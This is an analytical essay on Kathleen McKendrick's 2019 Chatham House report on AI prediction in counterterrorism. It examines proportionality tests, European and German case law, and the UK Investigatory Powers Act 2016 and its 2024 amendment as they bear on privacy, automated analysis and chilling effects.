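# Kathleen McKendrick on privacy and human rights risks of AI counterterrorism prediction

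## McKendrick's 2019 report and the legal test it applies

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published Kathleen McKendrick's research paper *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* in August 2019. In it, McKendrick considers whether liberal democracies may use artificial intelligence to search the data of whole populations for terrorists. She concludes that they may, under conditions that existing law did not meet. Much of the paper is about how such searches would affect privacy and other human rights.

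When she wrote the report, McKendrick was a major in the British army and a chartered engineer. She had served in Iraq and Afghanistan and had taught counterterrorism to NATO personnel at a centre in Ankara. She was a visiting research fellow at Chatham House in 2017–18. Her degrees are in engineering and international relations, and she thanks Lorna Woods of the University of Essex for help with the law. The report's views are her own, since Chatham House holds none as an institution.

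### From known suspects to everyone

Terrorism investigations traditionally start with a suspect or a partly discovered plot and work outwards to accomplices, and officers get access to a person's data only if that person is linked to an existing investigation. McKendrick considers a different method, which she thinks AI has only recently made plausible. The authorities examine everyone's routine activity and pick out the people whose activity resembles that of terrorists. The data includes records of who contacted whom, internet connection records, locations, purchases and social media posts. Private companies hold much of it.

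Predictive AI uses machine-learning models to infer from data who may be involved in terrorism, or where and when an attack may happen. The model derives a pattern from examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer, and then looks for that pattern in new records. In ordinary "big data" work, a human analyst may instead type specific queries into a large database. McKendrick illustrates the predictive method with SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency. According to leaked documents, its model learned how a small group of known terrorist couriers used their phones, then sorted 55 million phone users in Pakistan by whether they matched. She does not think SKYNET worked well enough to use on its own, and she calls accurate prediction in general "speculative but feasible".

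Such a model needs bulk data, meaning data about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to the authorities. The human rights problem arises because a predictive search has to begin with people the state has no reason to suspect, whereas the older method investigates people it has some reason to suspect.

McKendrick's case for considering predictive AI in counterterrorism is partly about cost. Surveillance used to be expensive, which limited how many people a state could watch, but cheap storage and automated analysis are removing that limit. She expects facial recognition to make fully automatic CCTV monitoring possible, and text analysis to "understand" private messages without a human analyst. If a state can watch anyone, a good method for deciding whom to watch protects the people it leaves alone. She describes counterterrorism as an optimisation problem in which the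 state seeks security for most citizens with the least infringement of their rights. She acknowledges that the argument only works if the predictions are good.

### The legal test

Two European courts matter to the analysis. The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg court) applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK. The Court of Justice of the European Union (the EU Court of Justice) applies EU law, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but its new rulings no longer bind the UK.

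The Convention and the EU Charter each have an Article 8 that bears on surveillance. The Convention's Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The Charter's Article 8 protects personal data, and its Article 7 covers private life. The two courts' case law also draws on freedom of expression, which each text protects separately. *Mass surveillance*, a joint factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, summarises this case law.

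Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several purposes, including national security and public safety. Showing that a measure intrudes on privacy is therefore not enough to establish a violation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide *Surveillance measures*, the court in terrorism cases asks first whether there was an interference, then whether it had a basis in law, and finally whether it was necessary to protect a legitimate interest.

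McKendrick likewise requires a legal framework, a legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. For the detail of necessity and proportionality she turns to a British case, the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had ordered the whole UK financial sector to stop dealing with an Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Reed, one of the judges, set out four questions, which UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes in full. In shortened form:

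1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Could the authorities have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Does the harm to the rights of the people affected outweigh the likely benefit?

McKendrick reads the first three questions as establishing necessity and the fourth as the final weighing, which judges often call a fair balance. The need for a legal basis is separate and comes before all four.

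In an invented example, a government trying to catch bomb-makers requires every garden centre and pharmacy to send in its card payment records each night. A model compares the purchases with those of past bomb-makers. By morning the system has deleted everything except the close matches, which go to an officer.

The nightly collection interferes with the privacy of everyone who bought compost that day. A published statute could supply the legal basis if it said which shops must send what data, who may look at it and for how long, but a private letter from a minister to the retailers could not. Preventing bombings is clearly an important enough aim. Whether the collection is rationally connected to that aim depends on whether bomb-makers shop differently from gardeners and whether they pay by card. The collection fails the test if a less intrusive alternative, such as having shop staff report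 unusual purchases of a few listed chemicals, would find nearly the same people.

If the scheme passes the earlier parts of the test, a court still has to weigh what pharmacy purchases reveal about people's health against the number of attacks the scheme would plausibly stop. The court must also consider what the officer does next. A quiet check against police records does very little harm to an innocent gardener, but a dawn raid does a great deal, so the same model could be lawful with one follow-up and unlawful with the other. McKendrick herself says that proportionality depends partly on the nature of the intervention and on how often the model is wrong.

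The four questions leave a lot of room for judgment. The second requires a government to show only that its measure logically furthers the goal, as UK Human Rights Blog explains. Lord Reed warned judges applying the third not to substitute their own view of exactly where to draw the line, because a judge can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure. In *Bank Mellat*, the whole court approved Lord Reed's statement of the test but split five to four on whether the Treasury's order was proportionate, with Lord Reed in the minority. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the majority thought it arbitrary to single out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk.

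British courts still use the test. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the UK Supreme Court applied the same four stages. At each stage, the judges gave ministers wide latitude on national security and foreign policy, because ministers answer to the public for those decisions and have experts and secret information that a court lacks. But the judges saw no reason to think ministers were better than the court at assessing the harm to the people under sanctions. A government defending predictive AI would presumably ask for similar latitude. It would help most at the second stage, where the government may be the only party that knows how well its model works.

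McKendrick presents this test as an account of what the two European courts require, but the detail comes from a domestic judgment about a bank. Lord Reed said in that judgment that the Strasbourg court works in "a relatively broad-brush way" and that national courts cannot simply mirror it. According to the European Court of Human Rights and EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Strasbourg court considers legality and necessity together in surveillance cases and examines whether domestic law, as a whole, contains adequate safeguards against abuse. Duroy and Scheinin (2026) go further in *National Security as Exception*, arguing that in mass surveillance cases the court has "effectively abandoned structured proportionality review" and now treats national security as a de facto exception to Article 8, when it should be an aim that still needs justifying. If they are right, the four questions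 are a better guide to how a state ought to justify predictive AI than to how the Strasbourg court would rule on it.

The EU Court of Justice has been more demanding. McKendrick notes that it requires "strict necessity", which she breaks down into targeted surveillance, limits that follow from the surveillance's purpose, precise and objective rules, and effective safeguards. A search that begins with everyone's data would clearly have trouble meeting the targeting requirement.

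### The thesis and its conditions

The law McKendrick was writing about focused on which data an agency may obtain and dealt much less with what the agency may do with them afterwards. She proposes giving government agencies broader access to the less intrusive kinds of data about the public, including their own citizens, in return for strict rules on how the agencies analyse them. She acknowledges that this would mean the "wholesale collection and analysis of portions of domestic citizens' data", which she says liberal democracies did not then entertain for counterterrorism.

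Her conditions for it are spread over the last two chapters:

- The agency validates each model before using it. It measures how many of the people it is looking for the model finds, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it performs equally well across different groups.
- The first stage of analysis runs without human readers, on the theory that a machine intrudes less than a person does (she admits that nobody has settled this).
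- Technical controls prevent misuse. For instance, only pre-authorised models could query the dataset, so that an analyst could not look up a neighbour, and the system would keep access records.
- Access to a given kind of data continues only if those data have enough predictive value.
- A human being who understands the model's limits makes the decision before any intervention. The model's output is a cue for attention and never proof.

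The conditions on validation and predictive value both concern the second of Lord Reed's questions, and McKendrick asks for more than British law does. A court may accept that a measure logically furthers its aim, but she wants figures showing that it does, and she wants the agency to retire models that fall short.

To validate a model, an agency also needs historical data about real people, and McKendrick concedes that using them compromises privacy "with no immediate causal link to a legitimate aim". She would accept this only where there is a reasonable chance of producing a useful model. The first experiment therefore has to be justified by an estimate of that chance, before anyone has the evidence needed to answer the four questions. She says that somebody must decide whether to allow such experiments, but does not specify who.

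### Where the report places each risk

The report divides the problems with current uses of AI into human rights problems and practical concerns, then weighs the opportunities and risks of wider use. It lists privacy and the lack of redress (a way to challenge an intrusion and have it put right) as human rights problems. It treats bias as a practical concern, in a passage on the lack of common validation standards. Chilling effects, where people hold back from lawful speech or association because they feel watched, appear only among the risks of wider use, as does the worry that computer predictions will erode standards of proof.

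McKendrick names freedom from unfair discrimination as a human rights principle in her summary, but in the body of the report she treats bias mostly as a defect that better testing would catch. When she turns to chilling effects, she acknowledges that her discussion of proportionality has so far considered only intrusion on individuals. The balance she has described therefore leaves out harm to society as a whole.

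### A misreading of her conclusion

In their literature review, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) misstate McKendrick's conclusion. They set out a version of the Supreme Court's test and write that, according to McKendrick, predictive analytics "would be impermissible" under it. Citing pages 14 to 16 of her report, they give two grounds: the analysis would cover the whole population and so be "inherently disproportionate", and it would fail the requirement of necessity.

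Under the heading "Inherent disproportionality", McKendrick describes an objection that she introduces as "one of the specific areas of concern" about the technology. She discusses necessity when explaining why the EU Court of Justice had ruled against UK data retention powers. She writes that methods that analyse all data "might be considered disproportionate" because nobody has tied them to a specific objective, and adds that blanket retention is not the fault in principle. She concludes that any framework for AI must prove its contribution to a legitimate objective as a condition for using the technology.

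In the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, McKendrick writes that using AI in counterterrorism "is not inherently wrong", and Chatham House repeats the phrase at the top of the report's web page. In the conclusion, she denies that predicting terrorism with AI should be "off limits" to liberal democracies. A reader who stopped at page 16 could still get the opposite impression, and she does think that the rules in force in 2019 made necessity hard to prove.

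Blanchard and Taddeo are closer to McKendrick than they suppose, because they too hold that intrusion is acceptable if it is justified, necessary and proportionate. They differ from her mainly on timing. They want an agency to assess how relevant each type of data is before collecting any of it, so that the needs of the model do not drive collection. McKendrick makes continued access depend on predictive value, which an agency can measure only once it has some data to test.

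## Bulk data, Article 8 and the Investigatory Powers Act

The objection that Blanchard and Taddeo mistook for McKendrick's own view is probably the most serious legal argument against predictive AI. A model needs bulk data because it can only pick out suspicious behaviour by comparing it with plenty of normal behaviour, nearly all of which comes from people of no interest to the intelligence services. According to the objection, a surveillance measure that covers everyone is indiscriminate, and therefore disproportionate whatever it achieves.

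McKendrick disputes only the last step. She concedes that collecting even harmless-looking or openly published data can interfere seriously with privacy, because someone who combines enough of it can infer a great deal about a person. But she argues that the legal fault is the lack of a link to a specific aim, not breadth itself. If she is right, a government could legally justify a blanket measure by proving that its model finds bomb-makers, since that would supply the missing link.

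She supports this with two cases, and neither fits it perfectly.

German police searched for terrorist "sleeper cells" by selecting people with certain fixed characteristics, such as religious affiliation, and checking them against other databases. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that the screening was unconstitutional. By McKendrick's account, it interfered with the rights of people under no suspicion when there was no specific threat, and the police had chosen the characteristics from impressions of earlier attacks, which was too weak an evidence base. A properly tested model would address the weak evidence but not the lack of a specific threat, since a permanent predictive search is meant to run when nobody knows of a specific plot.

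Her other case is the EU Court of Justice's *Tele2/Watson* ruling of December 2016. It went against the UK's Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014, under which ministers could order telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications. The court held that EU law rules out "general and indiscriminate retention of all traffic and location data" for fighting crime. McKendrick reads this as a failure of necessity, which is correct but incomplete. The court objected that the retention covered people without even a remote connection to serious crime, and it left room for retention aimed at groups or areas where objective evidence suggested such a connection. Good test results for a predictive model would not establish that connection, because the model is run to discover who has it.

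In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU Court of Justice relaxed its earlier limits, accepting that a state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security may order general data retention for a limited period. McKendrick's claim that blanket collection is not wrong in principle looks stronger after that ruling, though the court still requires such a threat.

### What the Strasbourg court decided in 2021

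McKendrick also relied on two 2018 chamber judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In June, the court found that Sweden's bulk interception of electronic signals complied with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because it covered only communications that crossed the Swedish border. In September, it found that the UK's regime lacked adequate safeguards and oversight, but held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the Convention. On 25 May 2021, the court's Grand Chamber, whose rulings are final, replaced both judgments.

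In *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom*, the Grand Chamber again accepted bulk interception in principle, and recognised that states use it to find threats they do not yet know about. It said that interception becomes more intrusive as it proceeds, from collection, through the use of search terms, to analysts reading messages and agencies keeping or sharing the results. It therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". A state must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, an independent body must authorise the operation at the start, and there must be supervision and independent review afterwards.

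The UK regime had three main defects:

- A minister authorised the warrants, without any independent body.
- Applications for warrants did not give the categories of search terms that analysts would use.
- Analysts could use a search term linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address, without prior internal authorisation.

The ruling concerned the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which newer legislation had largely replaced by then, so it does not cover the current law.

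In *Centrum för Rättvisa v Sweden*, the Grand Chamber reversed the outcome McKendrick cites, finding by fifteen votes to two that Sweden had violated Article 8 of the Convention. Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and it did not require officials to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence to foreign partners. Review after the event was also ineffective.

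McKendrick concluded from the Swedish case that a fairly broad limit on collection can be enough if the law is clear and independent bodies provide oversight. That conclusion is no longer safe to rely on. But the Grand Chamber's insistence on safeguards at every stage supports her view that the law should regulate what agencies do with data after they get it. If a model replaced search terms, the authorising body would presumably need to know what kind of pattern the model was meant to detect.

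Both cases were about intercepting communications, mainly international ones, and neither dealt with searching the purchases and movements of a country's own residents. McKendrick thinks the line between foreign and domestic data has lost much of its meaning, since a message between neighbours may pass through a server abroad. She may be right about the technology, but a government could not cite these judgments as approval for the domestic search she has in mind.

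### The 2016 Act

McKendrick mentions the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 only briefly. She describes it as still being adjusted after the High Court upheld a challenge to parts of it in April 2018, and she does not examine its bulk powers individually.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives the intelligence services four bulk powers. They may intercept communications, acquire records about communications, and hack equipment, all in bulk, and they may keep and examine bulk personal datasets. These are sets of personal data, mostly about people of no intelligence interest, that a service holds electronically for analysis. Examples include travel records, passport details, financial data and telephone directories, according to the *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), which David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, carried out for the government.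 Warrants for these powers normally need authorisation from a Secretary of State and approval from a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. This "double lock" supplies the independent authorisation missing under the 2000 Act.

The campaign group Liberty has challenged the 2016 Act in court for years, with mixed results. In April 2018 the High Court ruled that the rules on retained communications data breached EU law because access was not limited to serious crime and did not need prior independent approval. The government changed the rules later that year. In July 2019, shortly before McKendrick's report came out, the High Court rejected Liberty's argument that the bulk powers were incompatible with the Convention. Liberty won a narrower point in 2022, when the court held that the intelligence services need independent authorisation to obtain communications data for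 ordinary criminal investigations. In August 2023 the Court of Appeal left the main bulk powers standing, but protection for journalists' confidential material had proved too weak, and Parliament strengthened it for bulk hacking in 2024.

### Does the law regulate use?

McKendrick complains that the law regulates access to data more than its use. This matters to her argument because, without rules on use, it is hard to show that keeping the data serves a legitimate objective.

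The complaint partly reverses how the 2016 Act treats bulk personal datasets. Part 7, which covers them, regulates how the services retain and examine the data but, as Anderson points out, not how they acquire it. A warrant must specify the operational purposes for which staff may examine a dataset. Any selection of data for examination must be necessary and proportionate, and the reasons must be recorded.

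But these rules suit an analyst who types in a question about someone, and they do not require anyone to measure how often a model is right. Anderson came close to McKendrick's position here. He thought the Act's focus might need to shift from how agencies acquire and retain bulk data to how they use it, including with AI. He also thought the Act might need to cover algorithmic fairness and discrimination as well as privacy. He left these changes for a later reform because he expected the whole Act to need replacing for the 2030s.

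The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 went in another direction. It added a Part 7A, in force since 14 October 2024, for bulk personal datasets in which people "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". An agency deciding whether a dataset qualifies must consider all the circumstances, and in particular five factors:

1. the nature of the data;
2. how far the individuals made it public themselves or consented to its publication;
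3. if someone has published it, how far they did so under editorial control or professional standards;
4. if it is in the public domain, how widely known it is;
5. how far others have already used it in the public domain.

An agency can also obtain a "category authorisation" for a whole type of dataset. Once a Judicial Commissioner has approved the category, the agency can authorise individual datasets within it without going back to a judge. The two regimes compare like this:

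| | Part 7 warrant | Part 7A authorisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | A minister, with a judge's approval | The agency, with a judge's approval unless the dataset falls within an approved category |
| What it must be necessary for | National security, serious crime, or economic well-being where relevant to national security | Any function of the intelligence service |
| What the judge considers | Necessity and proportionality, among other things | Whether the expectation of privacy is low or absent |
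| Statutory test when staff select data to examine | Selection must be necessary and proportionate | None in Part 7A |

In urgent cases, an agency can go ahead under either regime and seek the judge's approval within three working days.

The amendment gives agencies much of the broader access that McKendrick proposed, without the strict rules on analysis that she wanted in return. Part 7A does not require an agency to validate a model, or to show that a dataset has predictive value before using it or renewing its authorisation. Its closest provision to a rule on use allows, but does not require, an agency to define a category of datasets by what it will do with them. Part 7A also weakens the link to a specific aim, since "any function" of an intelligence service is a very wide purpose. McKendrick's defence of blanket collection against the objection that it is disproportionate depends on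 that link.

Renewal would be a natural time to check whether a dataset had been useful. The 2024 Act extended ordinary Part 7 warrants from six months to twelve. Anderson, who recommended the change, had learned that no minister or Judicial Commissioner had ever refused to renew one. He inferred that with less frequent renewals, few datasets would be kept without justification, and noted that agencies must review their holdings anyway. The lack of refusals could also mean that renewal had been a weak check.

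### The case for lighter rules

The government's case for Part 7A is mainly about delay. Part 7 applied the same basic regime to an online encyclopaedia as to a sensitive database. Anderson found that MI5's median time to get a new warrant for a bulk personal dataset between 2018 and 2023 was over three months. Intelligence officers stationed abroad with the military needed a warrant to transfer a Ministry of Defence dataset to their own terminal in the same room. Anderson expected datasets such as news articles, academic papers, podcasts and company registers to qualify for lighter treatment. MI5 and MI6 estimated that these made up about 20% of their holdings, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, estimated about 8%.

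AI was a large part of the argument. Developers need to try one training set after another, and commercial partners could freely use data that the agencies had to wait months for. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) add that the old rules restricted the agencies' use of machine learning, "including training to avoid biases", because a model needs large and representative data. That is a fair reason to want more data, but it does not oblige anyone to check whether the resulting model is biased.

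The Home Office also stresses that staff training a model are not looking for information about the individuals in the data. It gives the example of a model that learns to spot weapons in images and passes images likely to contain them to human experts. Anderson reports that the agencies had so far used machine learning to sort large volumes of material for people to assess. On the public evidence, these uses are quite different from the population-wide prediction of terrorists that McKendrick discusses, and a weapon detector trained on public photographs raises few of the same problems.

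I find the case convincing for encyclopaedias and much weaker for social media posts.

None of the five factors concerns what an agency could learn by combining a dataset with others, which McKendrick saw as the source of intrusion when data is openly published. Anderson thought the intended use of a dataset might also be relevant to its classification, but the agencies did not develop the point and he did not pursue it. The agencies had originally proposed to authorise these datasets themselves, but Anderson insisted on a judge's prior approval. He also wanted a minister to authorise each category, for political accountability, but Parliament left that to the agencies.

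A different part of the 2024 Act comes closer to the search McKendrick describes. An internet connection record shows which online service a device connected to. Previously, an agency trying to identify an unknown person from these records had to know which service they had used and when. Under a new condition, the intelligence services and the National Crime Agency can search for suspicious patterns without knowing a specific time of access. The Home Office gives the example of devices that connect to real banking apps and malicious control points at the same time, which may indicate fraud. The search must be necessary and proportionate, and applicants must justify the services and period they want to search. They must explain their reasoning with "tangible supporting information", a looser standard than the measured error rates McKendrick asks for.

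### Private companies

McKendrick also worries about how much freedom private companies have with the data they hold. Governments might buy data they could not otherwise lawfully obtain. Some technology companies block government agencies from their platforms, but other firms can still get the same data, so she considers these bans mostly rhetorical. Companies also decide for themselves what to disclose about their counterterrorism work.

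Leaving counterterrorism to companies also has practical drawbacks. Before the murder of the British soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, a social media platform that used AI to find terrorist accounts had closed eleven accounts linked to one of the killers. One of them contained an exchange that, according to a parliamentary committee, was the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack. McKendrick suggests that companies might be given a statutory duty to counter terrorism, under government oversight.

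The 2024 Act deals with part of this. Its Part 7B covers cases where an intelligence service examines a bulk personal dataset on the systems of whoever holds it, such as a government department or a data company. Part 7 did not apply to such access, and in 2019 the body that oversees investigatory powers recommended that the government consider bringing it under oversight. The services now need a double-lock warrant for it, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by leaving the data where it is. But Part 7B does not regulate the company, which can still build its own models of its customers. The rules on bulk personal datasets also do not cover the police, although McKendrick notes that predictive methods have spread to policing.

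Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, raises further objections to both new parts in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*. It warns that the draft code for Part 7B could make it easier for the services to buy access to unlimited numbers of people's data from brokers, or to examine data that someone else has stolen. It also objects that the government used a code of practice to introduce the use of Part 7A datasets for building and testing machine learning models, when such an interference with privacy belongs in legislation. Part 7A itself does not mention machine learning.

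Privacy International returned to the subject on 3 November 2026 with *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, a study of how UK intelligence agencies use AI and how the law regulates them. It concludes that the 2016 Act leaves "serious gaps which can undermine rights", and that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in other areas of law. The group thinks the agencies are probably using AI for translation, summarising, sentiment analysis and profiling, among other tasks. Its evidence for this is indirect, and it explains in a companion article, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, that it had to piece the picture together from leaks, procurement requests and public statements. Its criticism of the law is better supported, because anyone can check in the statute that Part 7A has no testing requirement. The agencies may well test their models anyway. Anderson was impressed by their internal work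 on AI ethics and hoped they would publish more of it.

McKendrick and Privacy International agree that the law does too little to address how agencies use AI, but McKendrick would widen access, while Privacy International wants stronger safeguards and bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making. Privacy International also maintains that some of the UK's existing surveillance powers should not exist in a democracy.

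## Whether analysis by machine protects privacy or chills speech

McKendrick is willing to give agencies wider access partly because she thinks a machine may take less of people's privacy than a human reader does. McKendrick argues in three steps:

1. A program that collects data, analyses it and deletes most of it before anyone looks is not intrusive, or is at least less intrusive than storing the data for an analyst to read later.
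2. If the program runs early enough, the agency keeps less data.
3. A state could therefore justify wider access to the public's data for automated analysis, as long as the analysis works, no milder method would do, and the benefits outweigh the harm to rights.

The first step of the argument contains a strong claim, that machine analysis does not intrude on privacy, and a weaker one, that it intrudes less than storing the data does. McKendrick does not choose between them. She observes that many private companies tacitly accept the strong claim, such as Google in its handling of email. But she calls the matter "not a straightforward question", because the type of data and the nature of the analysis both matter. The argument also depends on agencies having standards for automated methods and being able to show that they meet those standards.

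She adds that nobody had yet "actively put forward" this argument in defence of government analysis. The UK government had come close in the High Court case that Liberty lost in July 2019, which Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*. Both sides accepted that obtaining and keeping data interferes with private life, but the government submitted that there is no "meaningful" intrusion until someone selects the data for examination. Liberty called this "dangerous and artificial".

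### A million messages

Suppose an agency copies a million messages in a day, each from a different person. A model scores them all, and within seconds the system deletes 999,900. An analyst reads the remaining 100. Everyone agrees that the agency has interfered with the privacy of the 100 people whose messages the analyst read, but people disagree about whether it has interfered with the privacy of the other 999,900.

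David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and the political scientist Mark Phythian think that people whose messages are filtered by a machine but not read by an analyst have suffered only a "potential" intrusion. In a passage that Blanchard and Taddeo quote, they say the potential for harm is negligible if innocent people are unaware of the filtering and no analyst ever sees their messages. They think how well this protects privacy depends on how efficiently the filter discards unwanted material.

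Lord Anderson described the law differently in an earlier review of surveillance powers. He wrote that the Strasbourg court finds Article 8 of the Convention engaged when an agency collects, stores and filters material, "even without human intervention", and that English courts had been slower to find this. The Grand Chamber's later judgment in *Big Brother Watch* also treats intrusion as becoming more serious at each stage. On that approach, copying and scoring the messages both interfere with a million people's privacy. The interference is more serious for the 100 people whose messages an analyst reads, which deletion prevents for the other 999,900.

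Under European human rights law, this rules out McKendrick's strong claim but not the weak one. If intrusion comes in degrees, scoring a message by machine and then deleting it can be less intrusive than archiving it for a year.

Whether automated filtering protects privacy then depends largely on the alternative. McKendrick compares it with blanket retention, which she describes as the default at the time. Filtering protects privacy better than that, because a deleted message can't later be searched, leaked or put to new uses under a changed policy. But she also wants agencies to have data that they do not currently hold, and the alternative there may be that they never get it. Suppose an agency's analysts used to read 100 of the 2,000 messages sent each day by suspects and their contacts. With the filter they still read 100, but the state now also processes the messages of another 998,000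 people.

Blanchard and Taddeo call this tendency "data creep". As agencies become able to process more data, they collect more, and AI adds to this because it needs large amounts of data to work well. Blanchard and Taddeo also reject the idea that harm is negligible if people do not know about the collection. Some harms fall on marginalised groups, or on institutions that uphold justice, whether or not any individual knows about it.

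McKendrick has a partial answer to data creep. Testing can show whether an additional type of data improves a model's predictions. She quotes John Hollywood, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who found diminishing returns in predictive policing. An agency that followed her rules would stop collecting data that added nothing. Part 7A of the Investigatory Powers Act does not require this, so her answer relies on the agencies' own restraint.

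### What remains after deletion

The second step, that the agency keeps less, is true of the messages themselves. But a system can delete a message and keep something derived from it, such as a risk score or a summary. If the agency also uses the messages to train its model, traces of them may remain in the model too. Babuta and colleagues describe two known attacks on trained models. One lets an attacker estimate the training data, and the other reveals whether that data included a particular person's. Researchers disagree about whether keeping a vulnerable model amounts to keeping the data.

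Quick deletion also conflicts with McKendrick's demand for validation. To find out what the model misses, someone has to read messages it would discard. If analysts read a random sample of 10,000 discarded messages, they would read a hundred times as many messages for testing as for investigation. The agency could test on historical data instead, but then it would have to keep that data.

### The agencies' case

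GCHQ commissioned the study by Babuta and colleagues from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. They argue that AI could reduce intrusion because people would review less personal data and more precise targeting would catch fewer bystanders. They also suggest that the agencies might have a positive duty to adopt better methods, since human rights law requires states to take reasonable steps to protect life.

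McKendrick also gives reasons to doubt that machine analysis protects privacy. A machine may flag material that no person would otherwise have looked at, and improper analysis may lead officers to take the wrong action. Several systems working together could intrude much more than each would alone. From the European case law, McKendrick concludes that nobody should assume automated processing is inherently less intrusive than human review.

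Analysts must record their reasons for examining bulk data, and inspectors were satisfied with the reasons that GCHQ's analysts gave. In the example above, an analyst might justify reading the 100 messages in this way, but the difficulty is that the model has already scored the other 999,900. Eric King, a surveillance expert, told a parliamentary committee in 2016 that there is an "intermediary stage" between collection and human review that may need its own safeguards. Babuta and colleagues similarly want the agencies to reassess proportionality whenever they apply AI to data they already hold.

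Their evidence came mainly from confidential interviews and focus groups, and they omitted or sanitised some content in consultation with the project's partners, so outsiders cannot check much of it. Even so, they were not especially optimistic about the technology, and thought that systems for predicting an individual's behaviour would probably be of limited value in assessing threats. If they are right, the privacy argument is stronger for sorting and translating material than for the search for unknown terrorists that McKendrick has in mind.

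### What the EU Court of Justice decided

McKendrick found little international case law on how automation affects proportionality. Her main example was the EU Court of Justice's opinion of July 2017, which blocked an agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada, partly because the data would be analysed automatically. In 2014 the same court said that the need for safeguards is "all the greater" when processing is automatic. Both times, the court treated automation as a reason for more protection, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that automated analysis itself protects privacy.

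On 21 June 2022 the court issued *Ligue des droits humains*, its second ruling on a passenger data system (Irion, 2022, *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*). EU law provides for government units to screen airline passengers automatically and pick out those who need further examination. According to *Case C-817/19* (2023), a commentary published by Cambridge University Press, the court upheld the directive that set up this screening but strictly limited how member states may apply it.

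When the units assess passengers against "pre-determined criteria", they may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review, according to the court's summary on IEU Monitoring. The court also worried that the opacity of AI could deprive people of an effective remedy, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), which calls the exact scope of the ban debatable.

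On a narrow reading, the court banned only models that keep adjusting themselves while in use. McKendrick had already ruled these out, because she wanted agencies to update models only in controlled steps, even if they might work less well as a result. A model frozen between updates could perhaps count as a set of pre-determined criteria. But freezing it does not make it easier to explain to a passenger why she was flagged, so the court's concern about remedies would remain. The ruling also deals with border screening rather than intelligence work.

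### What the German court decided

German judges have dealt more directly with data that a machine deletes before anyone sees it. In Bavaria, police cameras covertly recorded the number plates of passing cars and compared them with police records. The system immediately deleted any plate that didn't match, and an officer checked the image on a screen if there was a match. Germany's highest administrative court thought the practice did not interfere with the rights of a driver whose plate produced no match, or matched only because the machine had misread it.

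The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) overturned that decision. The judges held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the system records, even if it finds no match and deletes the data immediately. This departed from an earlier decision of their own. They kept an exception for data that a system collects without targeting it, for purely technical reasons, and deletes without trace because the authorities have no interest in it. The million messages would probably not fall under this exception, because the agency copies them to examine them.

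The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) went further. It concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and search them for connections. Hesse had bought software from the American company Palantir in 2017 and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. As bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* explains, the software was not AI, but the law's wording would have allowed AI, so the judges set their standards on the assumption that police could use it.

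The German judges held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it processes, separately from the original collection, because it can produce new knowledge. They also treated it as a distinct problem since the existing rules on reusing police data dated from a time when people did most of the reading, which limited how much data could be analysed. Automation is meant to remove that limit. McKendrick thinks machines protect privacy because no person looks at the data, but the judges point out that needing a person to look was itself a protection.

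The Federal Constitutional Court accepted part of her reasoning. It agreed that the analysis served a legitimate purpose and could find things that milder methods could not. It also said that the interference is less severe when matching takes seconds and a non-match leads to no further police action, which supports her weak claim.

But the court listed several features that make an interference more severe, and predictive AI has most of them. These features include searching without a suspect or a search term, looking for statistical peculiarities, and having a machine rate how dangerous a person is. Police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. A search for dangerous places is generally less serious than a search for dangerous people, so a model that forecasts where an attack may happen would have to meet a less strict test than one that identifies suspects.

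The judges struck down the Hamburg provision on precautionary analysis and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its version. Where automated analysis seriously interferes with people's rights, police need at least an identifiable danger to a particularly important interest, such as someone's life. The legislature can lower that threshold only by limiting the permitted data and methods enough to make the interference much less severe. McKendrick also proposes rules on use in exchange for freer searching, but she wants the range of data to grow. Her permanent search of the population would be difficult to justify under the German standard.

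### Whether people hold back

McKendrick treats chilling effects on speech as the main drawback of automation. Automated analysis might intrude less on each individual but still make everybody feel watched at all times. If millions of people stay silent as a result, the effect on public debate could be large, even though one person's silence may matter little.

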